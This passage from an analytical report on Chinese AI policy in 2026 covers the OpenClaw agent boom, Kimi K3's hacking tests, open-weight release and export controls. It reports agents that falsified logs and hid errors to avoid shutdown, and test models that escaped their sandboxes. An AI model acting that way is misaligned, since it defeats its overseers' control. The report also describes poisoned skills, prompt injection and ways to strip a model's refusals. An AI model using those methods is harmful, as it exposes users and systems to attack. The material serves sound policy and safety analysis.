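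Global Voices credits the OpenClaw craze with pushing Chinese models' token use above that of American models from March. The timing suggests this is not the full explanation. Gordon cites HSBC's finding that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in early February, a month before the queue in Shenzhen, among the nine most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The craze probably added to a lead that low prices had already created. Neither figure shows which company's chips ran the models.

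Local governments joined in that month. Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is based, published a draft plan on 7 March, according to Caixin's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026). It offered up to 2 million yuan for individual projects and up to 10 million yuan in seed funding. It would also subsidize "Lobster Service Zones", where people could have OpenClaw installed for free (Han (2026), *Longgang releases draft plan to support OpenClaw development*). The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reported that the district presented the package as part of its AI Plus work. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counted six districts that issued drafts within a week, with nearly identical measures and offers of up to 20 million yuan.

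### What could go wrong

An agent with access to someone's email and files can do a lot of damage by misunderstanding an instruction. Gordon mentions agents that deleted emails and libraries of code. Attackers can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, which CAISI tried on DeepSeek's models. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in the page.

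Attackers can also compromise agents through add-on skills. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes SkillJect, a system researchers built to produce poisoned skills for programming agents. It hides malicious code in a helper script and writes innocent-looking instructions that lead the agent to run the script. The attack worked 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for cruder injections. Safety filters caught plainly malicious instructions but missed those that looked like an ordinary step in a task.

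Training a model to give acceptable answers doesn't solve this. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, tested agents built into devices in the first quarter of 2026. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. China's mandatory test checks only for harmful content.

### Who warned whom, and when

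| Date in 2026 | Promotion | Warnings and safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | | 13 Chinese companies sign commitments on agent safety |
| 5 February | | Industry ministry's vulnerability database warns about some versions of OpenClaw |
| 7 to 9 March | Longgang and Wuxi publish draft subsidies | |
| 10 March | | CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, warns of badly configured installations |
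| 11 March | Baidu installs OpenClaw for visitors in Beijing | Vulnerability database gives detailed advice; press reports limits on official use |
| 12 March | SenseTime connects its office assistant to OpenClaw | |
| Mid to late March | | State security ministry publishes a manual; TC260 sets up its AI safety group |
| 8 May | Three national agencies issue guidelines to spread the use of agents | The same guidelines set out controls on them |

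The February warning came about three months after OpenClaw's release but a month before the crowds, so the authorities were not taken entirely by surprise. However, it was a notice from a vulnerability database, and Longgang still offered subsidies a month later. The March warnings reached far more people. CNCERT said that attackers could take over entire systems through badly configured installations (Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026)). Readers forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. The state security ministry called its guidance a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

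The vulnerability database offered "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). It told users to install official updates, limit the agent's exposure to the internet and follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow with an OpenClaw agent. People wanted one because it could reach their email, calendar and files, and restricting that access makes it less useful.

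Officials put firmer limits on their own offices. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, is stronger than what Bloomberg's sources described. Officials still accepted some agents. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster" that works inside the government's own network, behind its existing security.

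The warnings also favored Chinese companies, as the push for self-reliance did. Global Voices reports that they led many users to switch to Chinese versions and cloud services, which seemed safer. Cloud services can be safer, because the provider can repair every copy at once and limit what each one can reach, while a retiree with a laptop may never install an update. The AI Industry Alliance therefore concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and testing their security. But users who switched also put more of their data on these companies' servers and became regular customers.

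It is hard to know how much harm the craze did, because the accounts describe many ways to lose files or money but include no count of the people in China who did. The March warnings may have prevented many accidents, or there may have been few to prevent.

### Standards for agents, after the rush

TC260 started its new working group on AI safety on 20 March, made agents one of its six priorities for 2026 and drafted a guide to using OpenClaw, from installation to removal. It then published its 90-page report on agents, in which it proposes eight new standards. The committee wants six of them within one or two years, probably starting with a basic security framework. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents working together.

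The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published the first national policy for agents on 8 May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a translation. The agencies want developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may take alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

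That division would put much of what people did with OpenClaw in the lighter category. An office agent may have access to a company's email, customer records and bank account, so regulators may be able to judge its danger better by its permissions than by its purpose.

The May guidelines also promote adoption and self-reliance. The CAC official tied them to the 70% target, and the agencies want agents to work with Chinese operating systems. Just over two weeks earlier, officials had blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* sees this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

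Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which fits OpenClaw fairly well. The first warning and the companies' pledge came before mass use, most of the practical advice and the limits on official use came during it, and the standards and national policy came afterwards. This order may be tolerable for a tool that mostly endangers its own user's files, since officials learn from real accidents, but it would be much worse for an agent that could attack a power grid.

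### What Chinese developers and officials think AI is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues gathered from conversations that Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the definition isn't unique to China.

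Economic officials talk about AI in much the same way. In its explanation of AI Plus, quoted in Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, the NDRC calls AI a "core engine" for reorganizing production. Sheehan noticed that the State Council doesn't attribute the changes it expects to AGI. He quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote that the next stage of generative AI "isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!"

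Some analysts doubt that the leadership cares mainly about applications. Sheehan says that Julian Gewirtz, another American analyst, suspects the public focus on applications hides a push for AGI. Sheehan can't rule this out, but he thinks a plan this large shows that most of the effort will go into applications. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing is pursuing both aims, with wide use bringing commercial value and political legitimacy while frontier research secures self-reliance. DeepSeek fits this view. Graylin reports that the company is adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it considers them necessary for AGI.

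If AI is mainly a new kind of worker, the obvious long-range risk is unemployment. The AI Plus plan calls for assessments of the risk to jobs, and Sheehan says it is the highest-level document he has seen that addresses this risk directly. On this view, loss of control looks more like a management problem. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off.

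People can do these things, but during the craze many users gave a new agent wide access to their computers within minutes of installing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July from a test environment meant to contain them. Switching an agent off may not be simple either. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke this, so the rates don't apply to everyday use, but the results weaken the argument that a shutdown mechanism is enough.

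Other prominent Chinese researchers take the long-range risks seriously. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University warned in a lecture published in March 2026 that agents would create unpredictable, cascading risks. He also said deception by models was becoming more prominent and that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers, including those who build agents, to monitor for a catastrophic loss of control.

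Some of these people influence the rules. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs TC260's new working group. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but the group's first standards will deal mostly with problems that OpenClaw users already have. Zhang expects fully autonomous AGI to take another 15 to 20 years, which would be after the last target date in AI Plus.

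## Kimi K3 and the control of open-weight models

When an agent calls a model over the internet, the model's developer can add a filter or close the user's account. A developer gives up that power when it publishes a model's weights. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose backers include Alibaba, published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot calls it the largest open-weight system yet built. According to AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Technology shares fell after the release, as they had after DeepSeek's R1 (Chatham House's *What the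 UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026)).

K3 was available only as a hosted service for eleven days before Moonshot uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face on 27 July. On 17 July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the weights of such a capable model to be released. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote him in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* and argue that Beijing had good reasons to allow it.

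### How well K3 could attack a network

Four days before K3's weights came out, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests of the model's hacking abilities.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw to turn into a working attack. The model has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then gain the ability to read and change memory, redirect the program, and finally run its own code. That last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

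The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
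| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was well behind the best American models, but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break through a small, poorly defended network by itself. Ten attempts are too few to establish how often, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

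Even a low rate can be enough for someone who can keep trying. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

- 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert defenders. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had included a route to the end. The institutes also ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, so their overall cyber score for it is based only on ExploitBench.

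K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions of those models have them on. An ordinary criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that screens his requests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that when K3 broke out of the British institute's test environment in August, it didn't try to attack other companies' websites, as some American models had that summer.

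Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks open models can look strong on narrow tests but generalize less well than closed ones. But he warned in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the gap between models somebody can control and those nobody can was shrinking. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has an interest in the comparison, but K3's lead over GLM-5.2 fits what he says.

### Why the safeguards don't travel with the weights

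When someone uses a hosted model, the request goes to the company's server. A classifier may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. The company also keeps records, so it can notice a customer who asks many innocent-looking questions that add up to an attack.

All of these checks are programs separate from the published weights. The weights are files of numbers, which any compatible inference software can load without the company's classifiers. Another business that hosts the model can add its own checks, but someone running it privately has no reason to.

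Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's built-in refusals. Retraining all of K3 would take hundreds of chips, but methods that need less hardware leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on that alters the model's behavior. Users can also write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If one method fails, they can keep trying others without the developer knowing.

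The developer can't take the model back either. If K3's parameters take up half a byte each, a common level of compression, the whole model fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive:

- 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Moonshot could delete its files from Hugging Face and publish a safer version, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already made or make anyone switch. UK AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a developer permanently loses this control once the weights are out.

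Running K3 is much harder than storing it. The weights alone would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each. Running the model would therefore take two eight-chip servers, which would cost about 1.8 million dollars at the prices sellers in mainland China were asking in October. In an interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Zhipu cited this difficulty to defend open releases. He argued that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with a model this large, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has better models.

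The engineer is right about casual misuse, but a criminal can rent servers by the hour and needs only one copy of a model to carry out an attack. Hackers already use smaller Chinese models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Webster makes a better argument for the engineer's side, which is that an attacker also needs expertise and resources. Anthropic's Mythos looked so dangerous partly because a skilled security team with a lot of computing power was using it. It isn't clear how many people want to attack China, have those skills, and are held back only by the quality of today's open models.

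Openness also has benefits for safety. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its research, because outsiders need the weights to study a model's internals. A hospital or bank that holds the weights can keep using the same model even if the provider changes or withdraws it without warning. But a developer has to weigh these benefits against the risks before releasing the weights, because it can't reverse the decision afterwards.

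### What Moonshot and Zhipu did next

Moonshot seems to have become more cautious. In late October Concordia AI reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Ding and Anderson wrote in November that Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Tencent had removed some from Hy4 before releasing it that month. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

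How much this helps depends on how Moonshot did it. If Moonshot only trained the model to refuse, someone with the weights could probably undo that training. If it left attack techniques out of the training data, an attacker would have to train the model on them, which takes more work and requires good examples. Even then, a model that is very good at repairing software will have learned a lot about how software breaks.

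Zhipu instead released GLM-5.3 in stages. Before publishing the weights in August, it did security reviews and warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings are meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before everyone has a model that might find them. This makes good use of the only period in which the developer controls the model. But it protects only the organizations that Zhipu warned and that acted on the warning, and their head start ends when the weights come out.

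These are the clearest examples so far of Chinese companies changing a model, or its release, because of what it could do to others. No Chinese regulation required them to. Ding and Anderson connect the changes to an export ban that the commerce ministry proposed in October, but Zhipu acted two months before the proposal. Two governments had also reported publicly in July that Moonshot's safeguards didn't work, which would worry any company with foreign business customers.

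### Why open weights suit a country short of chips

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. (Epoch AI's count of known clusters a year earlier implied about 20%, so Liang may have been counting only the best chips.) Publishing the weights helps a Chinese company cope with this shortage because other people's machines then serve many of its users. The company can still earn money from those users. Moonshot asks outside companies that host its models for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba has done the same with Qwen 3.8, according to Webster. Developers elsewhere also improve the models at their own expense. Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 Qwen-derived models on Hugging Face.

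Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which need demanding models to tune their software on. The Shenzhen team used DeepSeek's V4-Pro this way. With a closed model, Huawei would have to persuade the developer to share its most valuable files, the weights, and smaller chipmakers might never get them.

Foreign customers are more likely to trust a model they can host themselves. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to open its models to enter the market. Hosting the weights keeps a customer's data out of China, but it doesn't remove the model's political answers or its vulnerability to hijacking.

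The Chinese state has a similar reason to want the weights. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline and train it further on classified data. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars, argue that a foreign closed model exposes a country in three ways: data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the model, and the owner can cut off service. They say a domestic closed model solves only the first two problems. Being able to keep a working copy matters a good deal to a government that remembers ZTE being cut off from its US suppliers.

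Beijing also hopes for influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries use AI. Zhang calls the strategy "using technology to carry rules," meaning that countries that build on Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards too. A guest on the Trivium China Podcast said people in China had hoped for 15 years to create an alternative to American technology that would catch on internationally. Open models have come closer to this than Chinese chips.

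### What the companies want

Chinese companies' behavior suggests that the government did not tell them to publish their models. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. Its apps already have a huge audience, so it has less need to win attention by giving a model away. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after seeing how famous R1 made DeepSeek. Li described the aim as enlarging the cake before taking a bite.

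Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing weights. It published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Later that year it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, published the top Qwen 3.8 models, and released its next flagship without weights in November. Ding and Anderson present that last decision alongside the cyber restrictions at Moonshot and Tencent. It may have been a safety measure, but Alibaba had withheld weights at least twice before for what look like commercial reasons, since it runs China's largest cloud business and earns more when customers rent the model from it.

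The Chinese state benefits from open-weight models and permits them, but each company decides whether to publish its weights based on its own business. Start-ups with few chips and little fame tend to publish, while large companies with cloud services and established users are more likely to keep their models closed. This matters for safety because the pattern could change without any decision in Beijing. A start-up that becomes rich enough to run its models for all its users may stop publishing the best ones, and it would then be able to monitor how they are used.

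### From closed meetings to a draft rule

Chinese scholars had proposed limits on open weights before K3 appeared. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, held a roundtable on open-source technology. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem that neither the developer nor the regulator can trace published weights. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, suggested three tiers:

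- Basic, general-purpose technology would need only a filing with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology affecting national security would stay closed, or would open only within a tightly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone learn how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This would be much closer to what AI safety researchers ask for, because it is based on the harm a model could do. K3 would have risked being banned under the cyber criterion.

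Officials were also discussing restrictions in closed meetings that began in June. The commerce ministry led them, and the state planning agency took part (Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026)). Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended. Reuters reported in July that officials had suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. They had also considered limits on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of tiered control to the public.

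On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published the official proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (MOFCOM, 2026). The notice, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

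A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue is in force. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register first, even if the export is already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration before the rules were final, and suggests that officials want better information before deciding what to license. It also traces the ownership clause to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, the agent company whose sale Beijing had blocked.

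### What would need a licence

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. The item that affects K3 covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and inference faster. A model falls under the item if it meets any one of three conditions:

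- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as the world's top ten

The first condition doesn't yet catch anyone. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The shortage of chips makes the limit hard to reach. A full Huawei SuperPoD, working at the 34% utilization the Shenzhen team achieved, would need about 400 days:

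- 10²⁶ ÷ (8,192 × 1.034 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34) ≈ 35 million seconds

The second condition covers four Chinese models, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. It suits China, whose laboratories favor mixture-of-experts designs, because a count of training operations understates the capability of such models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so most of the next flagships would probably qualify. But companies choose how many parameters their models have, and a laboratory could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the paperwork. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under the limit.

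The third condition closes that loophole but is very vague. The ranking can be for overall performance, a particular skill, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, so under a literal reading a model could need an export licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world. The draft also doesn't say whose ranking counts.

A separate item covers models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes training on such data as a second condition that a large model must meet to be covered. The law firm treats size and training data as separate triggers, and notes that a model exempt from the data item isn't thereby exempt from the item on core technology. If the law firm is right, K3 is covered whatever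 data Moonshot used.

The ban covers AI that generates and alters malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, as well as high-performance agents built for those systems and models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would face a licence requirement rather than a ban, because defenders use them too. The best detectors of AI-generated images and video would also need a licence (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)). Restricting detectors may make AI safer, odd as that seems, because a forger who has one can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

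### Are published weights covered?

Announcement 48 excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so already published models are exempt, including the K3 weights released in July. This exemption is sensible because a ministry can't license something that anyone can already download.

The draft covers future releases but restricts them only lightly. A commerce ministry spokesman said in published answers to reporters that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could in most cases export as soon as they had filed a report. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft.

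| How a covered model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | No licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As weights published for everyone | Automatic licence |
| As weights delivered to one foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The order is strange from a safety point of view. A company would need officials' approval to give one foreign hospital a private copy of a model, but would automatically get a licence to give the same model to everyone, including criminals. A customer under contract is also much easier to trace than someone who downloads a file.

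Registration hasn't been much of an obstacle so far. On 22 October, within six days of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad could already use DeepSeek, so registration didn't open a new market for it. Concordia AI's headline for its analysis of the controls was "not the end of open weight".

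The largest unsettled question is how the ban on malicious code applies to a general model. Officials can grant an automatic licence for restricted technology, but not for prohibited technology. K3 can attack a weakly defended network, though nobody built it for that purpose. If a future Kimi model can attack a well-defended one, it is unclear whether Moonshot would only have to report the release or would be barred from publishing the model. A cautious company would reduce the model's offensive abilities before release to avoid testing the rule. That may be part of what Moonshot and Tencent did.

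Officials also have to decide what counts as a "lightweight" model on a device, and what would make them refuse an automatic licence. Foreign developers can't plan around these details yet. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) mentions Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen and now face uncertainty about future versions. Chinese companies have a reason to publish quickly, because anything they release before the rules are final will be exempt. ChinaTalk pointed out this incentive, which would be bad for safety if it led a company to cut its testing short.

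### Safety, leverage or protection of technology?

The commerce ministry justifies the controls mainly on safety grounds. Its spokesman warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-driven malicious code against sensitive systems, and said the controls would keep AI under human control (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The bans on cyberattack tools fit this explanation well.

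Most of the rest fits it poorly. A model's size or ranking is a more direct measure of its value than of its danger. The list also includes designs for advanced AI chips and methods for running large computing clusters, and the announcement also covers solar panels. ChinaTalk's account of the registration form lists the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy, but doesn't mention safety tests. The law firm's summary of dangerous uses includes cyberattacks but not help with biological weapons, which Huang's list would have put first.

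Chinese analysts quoted by the state-run paper said the purpose was to keep core technology from leaving the country (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Xi may see this as a form of security. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". The Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security", so a ministry official could sincerely describe the whole list as a safety measure.

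The exemptions also fit the needs of an industry short of chips. Chinese companies would get automatic licences to run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there and do joint research using foreign resources, all of which give them access to better hardware. Open releases would also get automatic licences, while the secrets a competitor would need to build the next model, such as training code and data, would not be released.

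A more combative commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 says China used to worry that others would cut it off, but now has something they want and can use it as a bargaining chip. China set a precedent in 2020 by adding algorithms to the catalogue while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, and has since used the catalogue for rare earths and battery materials. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the proposal to China's rivalry with the US. The ministry denies that the proposal is aimed at any country, but it promises to reward members of the new Shanghai-based organization with easier exports.

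Open weights give China little leverage, however. China can stop shipping rare earths to a factory that needs more every month, but it can't stop a company in Texas from running K3. It can only threaten to withhold later models, and a customer that already has a good model installed has time to find another supplier. If leverage were the main purpose, Beijing would be restricting open releases rather than licensing them automatically.

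The draft is therefore mostly meant to protect technology, though it also reflects a real but narrow concern about cyberattacks. It could still matter a great deal for safety, because the content test doesn't cover weights uploaded to a foreign site. Registration gives the government its first formal notice of such releases, and the licence would give it a legal way to block one. For now, though, the officials who receive that notice work on trade, and the announcement doesn't require them to find out what the model can do.

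## Do Chinese models have weaker safeguards, and is chip scarcity the reason?

Chinese trade officials don't have to test a model before its weights go abroad. Other organizations do test Chinese models, but most look at one model at a time, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Finding out whether Chinese safeguards are weaker in general requires giving Chinese and American models the same tests and repeating them as new versions appear, which Concordia AI has done since 2025. In its first results, two American developers ranked ahead of all the others, including the other American ones.

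### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Brian Tse founded the consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing and runs it, according to *Chinese AI*, an interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Concordia AI calls its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform independent. Its summary of the platform's first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* (2025), does not name a funder. Concordia AI works with TC260 and needs good relations with Chinese developers, so its finding that American models had the best safeguards is unlikely to be biased in their favor.

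The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI scores each model's capability and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The capability score measures what the model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and tells the truth. Concordia AI then combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for very capable models with poor safeguards.

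The summary doesn't give the formula. One simple way to combine the scores, used here only as an illustration, is to multiply capability by the safety that is missing. Suppose a developer replaces a model that scores 60 for capability and 70 for safety with one that scores 80 and 75:

- old model: 60 × (1 − 0.70) = 18
- new model: 80 × (1 − 0.75) = 20

The new model has better safeguards, but its index is 11% higher because its abilities grew faster, so a rising index doesn't prove that safeguards are getting worse. For the same reason, a Chinese model could have a lower index than an American one because it can do less.

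Concordia AI also lists the models that are least safe for their level of capability. A model makes this list if no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scores 65 for capability and 55 for safety would be left off if another scored 70 for capability and 50 for safety. Most of the models on the list were reasoning models, which scored far higher than non-reasoning models for capability but about the same for safety.

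### What the monitor has found

Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the indices of different model families moved in different directions.

| Model family | Developer | Risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | OpenAI and Anthropic | Low and steady in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax | Early peak, then a fall in cyber, biological and chemical risk |
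| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise in biological risk |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods on each model. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance, and a fifth scored below 60. GPT and Claude were the only families that stayed above 80 throughout. Chinese models had weaker safeguards than these two families, but so did Google's and xAI's models.

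Safeguards against biological misuse were poor almost everywhere. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than four in five, while 35% refused fewer than one in five. Four models had become better than human experts at troubleshooting biological procedures. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. This matters for China because it releases many of its best models with open weights.

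In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of the year, but safety against loss of control was stagnating. A developer can improve safeguards against misuse by the familiar method of collecting harmful requests and training the model to refuse them. Training a model not to deceive people is much harder, because the model may learn only to deceive them less obviously. In the 2025 report, only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control.

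Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In the year covered by the first report, the highest index any model had reached rose by only 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. Part of the difference is surely real, because models became much better at hacking in 2026. But the best models had already scored 88 and 92 out of 100 on two of the cyber tests in 2025, and those scores could not have risen severalfold. Unless safeguards collapsed, which would contradict the first-quarter finding, the new version probably uses harder tests or a different scale, so it would be a mistake to treat the two versions' results as one continuous series.

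### CAICT's tests of coding models

The Chinese government tests AI safety through CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes this work in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. CAICT started its safety benchmark in April 2024 and uses its ties to the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results.

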